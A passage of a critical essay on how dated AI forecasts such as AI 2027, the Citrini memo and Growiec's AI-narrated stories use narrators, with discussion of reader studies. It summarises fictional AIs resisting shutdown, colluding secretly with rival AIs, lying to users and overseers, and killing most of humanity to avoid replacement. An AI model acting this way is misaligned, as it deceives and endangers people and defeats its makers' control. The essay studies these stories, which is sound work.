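His answer holds for the framing text. The website calls the story "one of many possible futures", and the print preface says that "much of this is guesswork". But these warnings apply equally to the whole story, and the narrator states a carefully modelled date and a placeholder like Vance's victory in the same tone. Readers who accept the warnings still don't know which parts to doubt most. Huang complained about these mixed signals, asking why the story fixed readers' attention on one path if the range of possible outcomes was so wide.

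Harms made a similar complaint, although his single most likely year for humans losing control of AI was 2028, close to the scenario's own date. He called the story "unrealistically smooth" because it leaves out surprises. He also objected to the chapter title "China Wakes Up" because he thought societies mostly change their minds gradually, not in a single moment. He found the President too sane and predictable. Dai similarly thought that people's oddities, which affect which products and policies exist, are "smoothed away" in the story.

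Up to the October vote, nearly every setback in AI 2027 comes from the AI race itself. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage, and a whistleblower leaks a secret memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times. No unrelated war, financial crash or scandal interrupts the story, although the team's own war games had produced a coup and a countercoup.

An omniscient narrator makes this smoothness more misleading. If a narrator who knows everything doesn't mention a war, readers will assume that there wasn't one, whereas a narrator with limited knowledge may have missed a war somewhere else. The omission probably means only that there was no particular war to predict.

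### A presenter who warns his viewers

In July 2025 a video by 80,000 Hours introduced the story to a much larger audience. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers in which they can do good, including work on the risks of AI. In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), a post first sent to newsletter subscribers, the organization said the video was for people considering such careers and for the broader public. Presented by Aric Floyd, a former actor, it was the first long video from the organization's new video programme, whose YouTube channel is called AI in Context.

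Floyd is a visible narrator with opinions, and he often reminds viewers that "the scenario imagines" something or breaks off for what he calls a real-world note. Early on, according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, he warns them that they are getting the story "from a God's eye view with full information from your narrator". A member of the public living through it would know little about what was happening. The narrator of *AI 2027* never describes its own position as directly.

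Just before the warning, Floyd mistakenly says that the public will never see the full version of Agent-1. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 and begins holding back its best models with Agent-2. Floyd also repeats the scenario's loose figure that Agent-1 will take a thousand times GPT-4's computing power, and puts its predecessor at a hundred times, though the written figures work out at fifty.

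The video also does some of what Huang wanted. Before the committee votes on Agent-4, Floyd asks viewers to pause and think about what they would do as members. Kokotajlo appears on screen to describe the future as a branching structure, of which the team could write only a part. After both endings, Floyd says that the story is "not prophecy" and plays clips of critics. One calls how easily the AIs become safe in the hopeful ending "a fantasy story". Another argues that the public would never accept either ending unless democracy had collapsed.

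Floyd then tells viewers that none of these experts doubts that a wild future is coming, and that they disagree only about whether it will arrive before today's kindergarteners finish college. This fairly summarizes the critics who expect the same events to take longer. But it leaves out the critic who thinks the public would refuse, and so presents an objection about human choice as one about timing.

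In December, 80,000 Hours (2025) published a review of the project. It had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views and got 8.9 million. Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that views had passed 10 million by March 2026. The average viewer watched 29 per cent of the video. The warning about the God's eye view comes early enough for many viewers to have heard it, but the disclaimer and the critics come after both endings, when a large share had probably left.

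The team said the video succeeded partly because it is a story, so people feel compelled to keep watching and "can sit back and listen". Huang worried that readers would take that attitude to the future itself. 80,000 Hours admitted that they had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what anyone did, and that they wanted viewers to act but weren't sure how.

### Rival AIs and a more secret plot

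In January 2026 another scenario, about 6,000 words long, changed two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. It came out of a research training programme, in collaboration with the AI Futures Project's team. OpenBrain no longer has a clear lead, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the time. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it. Agent-4 also resists when humans try to shut it down. The scenario kept the year 2027, although it wasn't the writers' median forecast, so that readers could see what followed from these two changes.

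Treating a scenario as a controlled comparison helps answer the charge that it presents its outcome as inevitable. Readers who know *AI 2027* can see that changing the gap between the companies changes the outcome. But this requires reading both scenarios. Someone who reads the new one first finds another narrator who reports a single course of events as fact.

The narrator of the later story also needs to know more than the narrator of *AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers the theft of Agent-2 the morning it happens. In the later story, Agent-4 deliberately lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and neither the company nor the hackers realize this. Agent-4 and the Chinese AI then work together in secret. They put their chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent, decide this is too low, and negotiate with Elaris's AI to divide up outer space. The White House learns of the deal,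 but China and the handful of other countries that sign the resulting arms control treaty do not.

The story also has diagrams after each period. The size of a company's box shows how much computing power it has, and the colour of an AI's box shows how far its goals match its developer's. Deep red means that the AI is working against its makers. At one point, scientists spend a week having two AIs test each other to find this out, and the results leave them uncertain, but readers can tell from the colour.

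### What a narrator without secrets would miss

*AI 2027* states at several points who knows what, so a reader can work out how it would look with a narrator who knew only what the public knew.

| Month in 2027 | What the narrator reports | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself | OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2; only insiders, some officials and Chinese spies know its full abilities |
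| February | China steals Agent-2 | The story mentions no announcement |
| March | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers | OpenBrain hasn't released it |
| July | OpenBrain claims to have built AGI | The claim, and a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini |
| September | Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself | Nothing about Agent-4 |
| October | A committee weighs whether to stop using Agent-4 | A leaked memo and a newspaper headline about a secret AI "Out of Control" |

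A public narrator could report almost nothing about the first half of 2027 except military movements around Taiwan and perhaps some rumours. Agent-3-mini would then seem to appear without warning. In October, this narrator could report that insiders suspected Agent-4 and that the company called the evidence inconclusive. The narrator could not report that the insiders were right, although the whole plot depends on it.

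The comparison depends on OpenBrain keeping its secrets. Harms expected Agent-2 to be more of an open secret, since AI researchers love to talk about their successes and companies need to release products to attract talent and investors. If he is right, a narrator who followed the news and the gossip could tell more of the story, but would have to sort good rumours from bad ones.

Limiting what the narrator knows would make the forecast seem less certain and show readers what it might be like to live through these events. It would also defeat one of the forecast's purposes, which is to describe how an AI might come to work against its makers without anyone being able to prove it. A narrator who can't see an AI's goals can't tell that story while it is happening. A writer can include such secrets and still explain how the narrator knows them by setting the narration years later, after investigators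 have opened the records.

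## The historian who looks back from a later date

A narrator looking back years later knows how events turned out. Fiction writers used this kind of narrator long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), the British army officer George Chesney had an old volunteer tell his grandchildren how a German-speaking army had conquered England fifty years earlier. Chesney wanted army reform, and his story alarmed so many readers that the prime minister, William Gladstone, spoke out against it.

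In *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), H. G. Wells pretended to be editing the notes of a dead diplomat who had dreamed of reading a history book published in 2106. In that history, Germany and Poland go to war over Danzig in January 1940, four months after the real war began. Wells got the date nearly right but not the course of the war, which in his version lasts about ten years and has no winner. W. Warren Wagar, a historian who had studied Wells, followed the model in *A Short History of the Future* (1989), in which an old historian writes for his granddaughter in the year 2200. Wagar published a revised edition after the Soviet Union collapsed.

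### From forecast to record

The past tense makes a forecast read like a record by removing the words that express doubt. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, quoted an example about DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, from CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the fictional investment memo of February 2026. An analyst would ordinarily have written that AI coding tools might make delivery apps cheap to build, that many rivals might then appear, that drivers might leave DoorDash for them, and that profits might fall. Each "might" gives readers a reason to ask how likely that step is. The memo's narrator instead recalls that coding agents "had collapsed the barrier to entry", that dozens of competitors launched, and that "the market fragmented overnight". Krugman restored the doubt in his response,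 "Could this happen? Maybe."

The historian also reasons in the opposite direction from a forecaster, starting with the outcome and asking what led to it. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Nils Gilman (2026) calls knowledge of the outcome his profession's special privilege because it makes historical explanation possible, but it also leads historians astray. Anyone who writes about Paris in 1789 knows that the Terror came four years later, and this knowledge determines which parts of 1789 she studies. The outcome starts to seem inevitable, though the future was as uncertain to people then as it is to people today. Gilman says some future historian will write bad history of this kind, explaining why 2026 had to turn out as it did.

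He traces every historical outcome to long-term structural forces, people's choices, and contingency, meaning accidents that nobody could foresee. He thinks scholars neglect contingency most. His example is the coronavirus, which appeared just as Donald Trump was seeking re-election and vaccine technology had matured enough to produce a vaccine in months.

A writer who invents a history has an extra reason to leave such accidents out. A real historian doesn't have to justify the timing of the pandemic, because it happened. If a scenario writer put an equally convenient accident in 2027, readers would suspect the writer added it to serve the plot. So an invented history will probably look even more inevitable than a real one, unless its writer deliberately tries to prevent this.

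### Experiments on known outcomes

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome. He gave people a short description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible results. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four results had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the description.

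People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, compared with 57 per cent among those who believed the British had won. The probability given to a Gurkha victory also rose, from 21 to 38 per cent, among people who believed the Gurkhas had won. Participants also changed their minds about which facts in the description mattered, as Gilman says historians do. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the result to answer as if they didn't, and the knowledge still influenced them.

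His participants believed what he told them about the war. Readers of a dated AI scenario know that nobody has seen 2028, so they don't have hindsight in his sense, and the size of his effect can't be applied to them. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied a situation closer to the scenario reader's in 1989. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was past or future and whether its outcome was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether the event was past or future made little difference.

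Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, drew on this study for the "premortem", an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. He wrote in 2007 that this kind of imagining makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But the experimenters looked at how many reasons people gave and what kind, which doesn't show that the reasons were right.

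If presenting an event as certain matters more than narrating it in the past tense, the future historian has less advantage over other narrators than one might expect. The present-tense narrator of *AI 2027* might prompt readers to supply as many reasons as a future historian would. Looking back from a later date may also help writers more than readers, because it makes writers look for causes they would otherwise have missed.

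### A memo from June 2028

James van Geelen, who runs CitriniResearch, wrote the memo with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor who once worked as an analyst at Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. They subtitled it "A Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future". Fortune (2026) called it a "postmortem dispatch".

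The narrator begins with that morning's news. Unemployment has "printed" at 10.2 per cent, "a 0.3% upside surprise", and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak. "Printed" is traders' slang for the release of an official figure. An "upside surprise" is a figure higher than analysts expected, so they must have expected 9.9 per cent. The scenario therefore includes an invented forecast as well as an invented result. The numbers are also consistent with each other, as real ones would be. Elsewhere in the scenario, the index peaks at close to 8,000, so a 38 per cent fall leaves it at about 5,000.

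The genre also helps, because investment analysts regularly write memos explaining what has just happened in the markets. Their readers are used to accepting the figures at the top, which come from official sources, and arguing about the interpretation below. In this memo, the figures at the top are the least reliable part. Actual unemployment was 4.3 per cent in the month before the memo came out.

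Making the historian an analyst also keeps the narrator's knowledge believable. An analyst in 2028 would know the unemployment rate, but a reader may wonder how the narrator of *AI 2027* knows what an AI secretly intends.

Some disputed claims enter the story as facts about how people talked. The narrator recalls that pundits popularized the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Whether AI could produce such growth is one of the main questions about the scenario. A narrator looking back as a historian can report that the phrase caught on without arguing, as an essayist would have to, that this kind of growth is possible.

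The narrator knows less than a historian in 2106 would, because the crisis is still going on in June 2028. In the closing passage, the narrator calls the fall in asset prices "far from complete" and leaves open whether society will adapt in time. CitriniResearch steps out of the role only on the last page of the essay, which is about 7,000 words long, and returns readers to February 2026, when none of this has happened.

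The closing passage caused a different confusion. The narrator, speaking in June 2028, says that human intelligence has always been scarce and that "we are now experiencing the unwind of that premium". On an investors' forum, a member named james22 posted the passage on its own, without its fictional date. Newsmax's *'AI Doomsday' Report Sparks Job Loss Fears* (2026) quoted the same words as the report's core thesis. Because the firm narrates under its own name, readers could easily mistake the words of an invented analyst in 2028 for the firm's view of 2026.

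The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) presented the memo's stock market fall as something that was going to happen: "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". The memo had been labeled a scenario, not a prediction, but its most precise numbers were also the easiest to repeat without that label.

### The market fall of 23 February

CitriniResearch published the memo on Sunday 22 February 2026. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, or 1.7 per cent, while the S&P 500 lost 1 per cent and the Nasdaq 1.1 per cent. Newsmax, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the memo had helped fuel the drop. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Meduza's *Доклад исследовательской группы Citrini Research привел к падению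 фондовых индексов в США* (2026) reported that Shah had expected only a small reaction.

Shares in some of the companies in the story fell much further than the market. DoorDash, which the narrator calls a "poster child" for disruption, lost 6.6 per cent. Visa, Mastercard and American Express lost between 4 and 7 per cent, and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone also dropped sharply. The software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell by more than 9 per cent.

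But journalists and economists found many other causes for the sell-off. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* noted that Anthropic had announced a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that banks still rely on, that same Monday. Shares in IBM, which sells the mainframes and services that go with COBOL, fell 13.2 per cent, their worst day since 2000. Meduza included IBM's fall in its account of how companies in the memo had done, so the same fall served as evidence for two explanations.

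| Suggested cause | What had happened | Who pointed to it |
|---|---|---|
| The memo | It spread across trading desks and social media over the weekend | Newsmax, City AM, Meduza, Bloomberg |
| A new AI tool | Anthropic announced its COBOL tool on the Monday | City AM |
| Tariffs | President Trump said he would raise a new global tariff to 15 per cent, after the Supreme Court struck down earlier import taxes | Newsmax, City AM, Krugman |
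| High share prices | Prices had recently passed 40 times companies' long-run average earnings, which is rare | City AM |
| Fear of war | Many people worried that the United States would attack Iran | Krugman |

The fall in software shares was not new either. Van Geelen, writing as Citrini, had already told the firm's subscribers in an ordinary essay on 11 February that "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice" companies. He described investors marking down any company that AI might hurt, whether or not it had lost business.

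Tariffs alone don't obviously explain why a food delivery company fell more than six times as far as the S&P 500, so the memo probably did some damage to the companies it named. But the way it was told was only one possible cause. The memo also had a new argument about middleman businesses, a list of named companies, and a writer many investors already followed. An ordinary research note with the same argument and list might have hurt the same shares. Van Geelen also published an essay on 11 February, less than two weeks before the memo, but comparing the two can't settle the question. The essay recommended companies that make physical things and didn't describe a crash, so the two pieces differ in much more than voice.

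News coverage of the memo is better evidence of the form's effect. Invezz reported the story's fall in share prices as a forecast, and Newsmax quoted the 2028 narrator as if the firm were speaking about 2026. Both were reacting to the way CitriniResearch had told the story. An essay that hedged its claims with "might" would have been harder to misreport in these ways.

Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, staged on 30 October 1938 as live news of a Martian invasion. He wrote that thousands of Americans panicked, although the programme occasionally reminded listeners that it was a drama. He thought Americans were ready to panic because the economy had just relapsed into depression and war was approaching in Europe. He thought tariffs and the threat of war with Iran had put investors in a similar state in 2026, so a "basically literary endeavor"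 with no new facts could frighten them.

Media historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938, which makes the comparison more useful than Krugman intended. Journalists have a reason to blame a national panic or a market crash on a single story, because that makes better news than a fall with five partial causes. Krugman warned that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Unlike people who tuned in late to Welles and might have believed that Martians were landing, nobody who read the memo could have believed that it was 2028.

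Some investors plainly understood that the memo was hypothetical. On the forum where james22 posted the closing passage, one member called it "a great work of fiction" but still expected massive changes within ten years. Another thought the rebuttals were as dumb as the memo, and said that the details of a hypothetical didn't matter because AI would be extremely disruptive anyway. These readers dismissed the dates and figures but accepted the broad conclusion, or already held it. In April, CitriniResearch joked that its hypothetical scenarios occasionally brought it death threats, though "only semi-credible ones".

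### Answers in the same voice

Two days after the memo came out, Citadel Securities (2026), one of the largest trading firms in the United States, published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight. *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026) opens like the memo: "The year is 2026. The unemployment rate just printed 4.28%". Flight used the same slang and an even more precise figure, but he took his from official statistics and listed where readers could check it. He also wrote that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year.

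Flight first objected to how certain the memo sounded. Economists struggle to predict job growth two months ahead, he wrote, yet the path of "labor destruction" could apparently be inferred "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario on Substack. The objection reasonably describes the memo's narrator, but it is unfair to the authors, who had claimed no such certainty.

He then disputed the story, arguing that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. If companies tried to replace office workers all at once, they would need far more computing power, its price would rise, and at some point people would be cheaper. He also disputed the idea behind "Ghost GDP". Under the rules of national accounting, when a country's measured output rises, spending on that output must rise too, whether it comes from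 consumers, companies, the government or foreign buyers.

At the end, Flight listed what would have to be true for AI to cause a lasting collapse in demand:

- companies adopt AI much faster than they do now;
- AI replaces nearly all human labour;
- governments don't respond with taxes or spending;
- new investment absorbs hardly any of the profits;
- nothing limits the supply of computing power.

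The memo presents similar conditions as a sequence of events, so readers consider them one at a time and each seems to follow from the last. Flight listed his five side by side, which shows that all of them must hold at once and that the conjunction rule applies. But his list describes an extreme case. Weaker versions of these conditions, such as a late or inadequate government response, could still produce a bad recession.

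Another reply, Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (2026), also uses a historian as narrator but tells an optimistic history. Bloch also dated his memo 30 June 2028 and began, "The unemployment rate printed 3.1% this morning." In his version the market barely reacts. He called the pessimistic case internally consistent but argued in his preface that its assumptions about technology and jobs had failed every test for two centuries.

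Either memo, read alone, sounds like an eyewitness report. Together they give two unemployment rates for the same morning, seven percentage points apart, so readers can see that the dateline and the decimal places are no evidence for either. The pair also illustrates Gilman's point that which features of the present will matter depends on which future arrives. His example is influencer culture, which future historians might treat as the origin of an era or forget as a passing fashion. Similarly, a historian of the crash would begin with the layoffs of early 2026, which a historian of the boom might hardly mention.

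### A history in the present tense

The blogger L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* in February 2025, a year before the Citrini memo. Its title suggests a historian in 2040 or later, but its narrator mostly uses the present tense and moves forward with the events, as in *AI 2027*. In the account of 2026, the narrator says that "Silicon Valley is exuberant" and that some people remain sceptical. The narrator uses the past tense to catch up on earlier developments, such as research from late 2025 on making AIs accept correction, and returns to the present tense when the account reaches 2027. Near the end, speaking from about 2040, the narrator forecasts that robot factories on Mars are set to cover the planet by 2055.

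The story is very specific. After a power struggle, the Chinese Communist Party commits to there always being at least a billion Han Chinese people who are free to have children. Former employees sometimes use AI to help them start violent cults. General relativity and quantum mechanics get a common mathematical framework.

When readers questioned such details, Rudolf L defended them mostly by supplying causes that the narrator had left out. Some readers thought that AI progress mysteriously slowed down around 2030. He answered that AIs keep improving quickly after 2028, but people stop noticing the gains because AIs still have to run expensive experiments and hardly anything depends on raw intelligence any more. On physics, he admitted that he was no expert and pointed out that his story claims a new framework, still short of experimental evidence, rather than a final theory.

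The story's claim about factories on Mars was specific enough for one reader to check. Mars has a surface of about 55 million square miles, so factories that start with one square mile need to double in area about 26 times to cover it. The reader thought a robot factory could double once a year, so this would take about 26 years, which roughly fits the date in the story. He also thought that much better technology would finish the job far sooner.

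The defence works less well where the narrator reports a solution without describing it. In the story, researchers know by 2027 how to train an AI so that it will or won't let people change its goals. One reader called this potentially very important and asked for the reasoning, while another thought the passage simply declared the problem solved. Readers of a real history would want to know who solved it, when, and whether others agreed. This narrator gives only the result, so the most consequential step in the story has less support than the factories on Mars.

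### How a historian can show doubt

Real historians often express uncertainty, noting that records are missing, that witnesses disagree or that a vote almost went the other way. A writer could have an invented historian do the same to show readers which parts of the forecast are weakest. Older future histories contain some devices that would help. Wells's frame has an editor piecing together a dead man's notes of a dream, and Wagar broke up his chronicle with letters and other personal documents.

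CitriniResearch's narrator does little of this. He admits that the mistakes of 2026 look obvious only in hindsight, but he is referring to how little people knew then, and he has no doubts about what happened or why. At the start of the memo he writes that the market "sold off 2% on the number", attributing the day's fall to a single cause. The real fall of 23 February was smaller, and within three days commentators had offered at least five causes for it. An analyst in 2028 would face the same disagreement about a crisis that had lasted for months, yet the narrator traces nearly everything to one self-reinforcing loop of layoffs, falling spending and more investment in AI.

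The narrator could have said that economists still disagreed about whether AI or tariffs had started the recession, which would have shown readers that the authors weren't sure of the cause. He could also have said that Congress came within three votes of a tax that might have prevented the recession. That would have shown readers a point at which people could step in, which Saffron Huang found lacking in *AI 2027*. A gap in the records could represent a range of dates, for example if nobody in the story can establish whether an AI first copied itself in March or in November.

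None of these sentences would make the narrator less sure of the outcome. A historian living through a crisis may be unsure why it happened, when it began or whether anyone could have stopped it, but he can't doubt that it happened. The most important doubt for an author writing two years earlier is whether the crisis will happen at all. To express it, CitriniResearch had to drop the narrator and remind readers what year it was, while Bloch wrote a different history for the same day.

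## The AI that tells its own story

An AI that narrates its own story speaks while events are still unfolding, so it can be unsure of things a historian would already know. It can also explain its own motives, which the narrator of *AI 2027* has to report from outside.

Among the main dated scenarios of 2025 and 2026, only *Agent 002*, by the economist Growiec, has an AI narrator from beginning to end. The closest works are the "AI autofiction" pieces on LessWrong and parts of Growiec's earlier story, *The Best of All Possible Worlds*. Almost all the evidence about the device therefore comes from one writer, and it is hard to separate the effects of the form from his habits. Growiec wrote both stories in Polish and translated them with GPT-4o (he remarks "oh, the irony" at the top of the first), so an AI helped choose the English words in which his fictional AIs describe themselves.

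### The official version

The narrator of *Agent 002* is a commercial product that a company called Misanthropic launches on 24 December 2028 as a Christmas gift to the world. In a prologue, the agent mocks people for imagining every intelligent being as human. It complains that the gods of ancient Greece behaved like ancient Greeks and that the Lion King thought and spoke like a person.

The agent then introduces itself in the language of a product page, claiming to want nothing except satisfied users. It contradicts this claim by saying that it enjoys new challenges and admitting that it is lazy. Many readers will probably take these remarks as friendly phrasing until the next chapter, when the agent withdraws the whole introduction as "the official version". It confesses that it suspects it has desires it can't examine. It has also refused some requests out of disgust while telling users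 that the requests broke company policy.

Literary critics call a narrator unreliable when the story gives readers reasons to doubt the narrator's account. At first the agent gives readers those reasons by taking back its own words. In the seventh chapter it asks itself, "How did I use to say it?" and recites the official line again, almost word for word. It now treats the line as a lost ideal and remarks that it would be beautiful if it were true. It also wonders whether it is only a machine for predicting text.

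In the later chapters, the agent stops correcting itself, and readers have to correct it. The agent says that it despises violence and is acting for the satisfaction of its future users. After killing most of humanity, it expects the survivors to be grateful within a few years.

Readers have much less reason to doubt what the AI reports about the world than what it says about itself. It says that about 9 per cent of people were immune to the virus it released, that another 4 per cent were never exposed, and that about a billion people are left. The figures are consistent, since 13 per cent of eight billion is about a billion, and no other voice in the story disputes them. Because the forecast consists of these events, the narrator's unreliability casts doubt on the AI's self-knowledge and self-justification but hardly affects the forecast.

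The agent is also vague about dates. After its launch it mentions 2030 once, and otherwise says "today", "yesterday" or "a few more weeks", while bracketed dots mark where time has passed. The account reads like a diary, which makes the forecast seem less precise than the month-by-month chapters of *AI 2027*.

### One event in several voices

*The Best of All Possible Worlds* uses an AI's first-person voice for only part of the story. It follows OnionAI, which OpenAI releases in 2030, and its consequences until 2036. In the preface, Growiec cites a median Metaculus forecast of early 2030 for AGI, so the release falls in the forecasters' median year, whereas *AI 2027* uses a modal year.

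The first chapter is a conversation between Lee, a worried programmer, and a colleague, with no narrator. News reports and interviews with members of the public follow. Growiec gives invented remarks to real public figures, and apologizes in his closing note in case he has misrepresented them. The AI's cheerful announcements to humanity and passages labelled as its hidden monologue appear between these pieces. One chapter is ordinary third-person fiction, in which Lee walks to work on 16 May 2034 and finds bodies in a park.

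The AI has killed 85 per cent of humanity that day, and the voices describe it very differently.

| Voice | What the voice knows or discloses | Name for the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| News report | The exact time; blames the AI on circumstantial evidence | "Mass death event" |
| The AI's hidden monologue | The number killed, how it chose them and its reasons | "population reduction operation" |
| The AI's public address | That it acted for people's benefit, with a personal justification for each reader | "humanitarian population reduction operation" |
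| Lee's wife Kate, two years later | What the AI has told people | "genocide" |

The differences also let readers see that the AI is selective about what it tells people. In its monologue it notes that the operation has freed energy for its own use, but in its address it promises to distribute the freed resources among the survivors. Readers of *Agent 002* can compare the agent's account only with its own earlier statements.

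The news report adds another twist, because the newsroom's human staff are missing and an AI editor has written it.

The monologues read like reports to a manager. The AI gives exact dates for its actions, records that user requests take up about 38 per cent of its working time, and never says that it is frightened. The monologues are labelled as being in the AI's internal language, so the English must be a translation, and readers may suspect that the words don't quite match what the AI means.

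The AI's monologues let readers know more than the characters do. Experts in the story argue about whether the AI is friendly, and one lowers her estimate of the risk of human extinction from over 90 per cent to about 30, although readers have already seen the AI planning in private. The disagreement makes the characters' uncertainty believable, but the monologues remove most of that uncertainty for readers, much as an all-knowing narrator would.

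### Motives in human words

An AI narrator raises a difficulty that the other ways of telling can mostly avoid:

1. A story told by an AI has to give that AI motives and feelings, and the writer has only human words for them.
2. People disagree about whether real AI systems have motives or feelings of this kind.
3. A narrator who says "I'm afraid" asserts both that there is someone there and that this someone feels fear.
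4. The grammar of the story therefore settles a question that the forecast leaves open.

In his closing note to *Agent 002*, Growiec calls his AI's consciousness "purely a literary device" and says that nobody yet has the tools to determine whether AI models are conscious. He expects the danger to come from superhuman intelligence and the ability to act on it, so his forecast doesn't depend on the AI being frightened. The AI in his story is frightened, though, and the disclaimer comes only after the fifteenth and last chapter.

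The form does not strictly require feelings. OnionAI's monologues contain phrases such as "I choose" and "I assess", which imply goals, but almost nothing about how anything feels. Growiec's forecast already assumes that advanced AIs will pursue goals, so these phrases add little to it. A writer can therefore give an AI narrator goals and leave out most of the feelings, though the result is colder and probably less absorbing.

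One defense of *Agent 002* is that readers aren't supposed to believe everything the agent says. An unreliable narrator can show the doubt directly. The agent asks what it means to feel, and considers inventing new words for its states so that people will stop arguing about them. An outside narrator could mention the debate about AI feelings, but couldn't show it from the AI's point of view.

The story's doubt is one-sided, because the agent retracts its denial of having feelings but never its confession. It says the question of whether it has emotions "torments me and fills me with deep anxiety", but torment and anxiety are themselves emotions. For a real system, a denial and a confession would both be products of training, so neither would be strong evidence of whether it has feelings. Growiec notes that models can produce convincing inner monologues. A more balanced version might have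 had the agent retract the confession too, leaving readers without a settled account.

Another reply is that without such a story, many readers would imagine no viewpoint at all. The agent says in the prologue that people either turn an alien intelligence into a monster or treat it like "a lump of stone". A reader who thinks of AI as a tool is unlikely to wonder what it would do if its makers planned to replace it. The agent's reasoning hardly depends on emotion. If its successor leaves people in charge, the company will shut the agent down and give the successor its computing power. So whatever its goals, the agent has a reason to prevent the replacement. First-person narration makes this argument easy to follow, and it works whether or not the agent is conscious.

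Agent 002 has a very human viewpoint, though, and sounds like an overworked employee. Two programmers from one department give it the same task and demand different results, and it resents the company for training a replacement when the existing model could have made the company a fortune. It makes jokes and mentions Icarus and Tolkien's dwarves. By the standard of its own prologue, the story is another Lion King. Growiec may intend this as a joke at the narrator's expense, but that is unclear from the story.

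Growiec tries to make the agent's mind strange. The agent describes hundreds of thousands of threads of thought that run in parallel, merge and split, and compares its consciousness to a whole river basin. But the prose has to present one thought after another, and the agent calls all of them "I". It says its main advantages over people include perfect coordination, because "All my threads are me". The pronoun therefore implies a forecast that many copies of a real AI, doing different jobs, would remain this united, which is an open question about the technology. Growiec lists perfect coordination between copies among the ideas he took from scientific literature for the earlier story, but in *Agent 002* the first person singular makes it seem obvious. He could have kept the question open by writing copies that disagreed with one another.

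### Experiments on stories told as "I"

Researchers have compared first-person and third-person stories mainly in health campaigns. Chen and Bell (2021) pooled 16 such experiments in a meta-analysis. First-person stories made people feel slightly more susceptible to the health problem and identify slightly more with the character. For both measures, the group averages differed by a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.10). At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the first-person version would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of the third-person version about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the voice made no difference. The confidence interval for susceptibility ran from 0.01 to 0.20, so the true effect might be close to zero.

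Wen's master's thesis *My word against yours*, with 222 participants, found an advantage for the first person on the same two measures. Narrative voice made no difference to how absorbed people were in the story or how serious they thought the problem was. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found only a small correlation (0.063) between stories and persuasion, and no significant effect for stories in print, which is how most people read dated AI scenarios.

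These results are hard to apply to an AI narrator. The narrator of a health story is usually the patient, and readers can imagine becoming ill too. But in *Agent 002* the narrator is the danger, and readers resemble its victims. Identifying with the narrator might therefore increase their sympathy for the AI without making them feel more at risk.

Similarity between the audience and the character may also matter. Siegenthaler and Fahr (2023), in *First-Person Versus Third-Person*, took it into account in an online experiment in which 364 people watched explainer videos about stress at work. The narrator of *Agent 002* runs on thousands of servers, but many readers know what it is like to have confusing instructions or to fear losing a job. Making the narrator so human may weaken Growiec's forecast, but it may also help readers identify with the narrator.

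A bystander can also narrate a story. *First-Person, Third-Person, or Bystander?* included this perspective in an experiment with 430 participants on mental health stories for students. In an AI scenario, the bystander could be someone like Lee, who helped build the system and can fear it without anyone having to decide whether the system is afraid.

### Experiments on human words for AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Critics have long assumed that it does. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, objected to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the program perceives things. Growiec's agent jokes that it doesn't need hallucinogens because it hallucinates every day for free.

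The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science between January and May 2026. They kept 815 of 900 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles seven or eight pages long. Four of the five packets explained either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each topic had a version with human terms and a version without them, so a model that might "think about" a problem in the first would "process" it in the second. The fifth packet, Doomsday, contained unedited excerpts from three non-fiction texts about the dangers of AI, including a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google.

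The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. With the two technologies combined, the data for 12 of the 13 outcomes were about 4 to 9 times more probable if human wording had no effect than if it had one. The result for the other outcome, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

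The Doomsday packet did change some opinions. The figures below show the average change on five-point scales.

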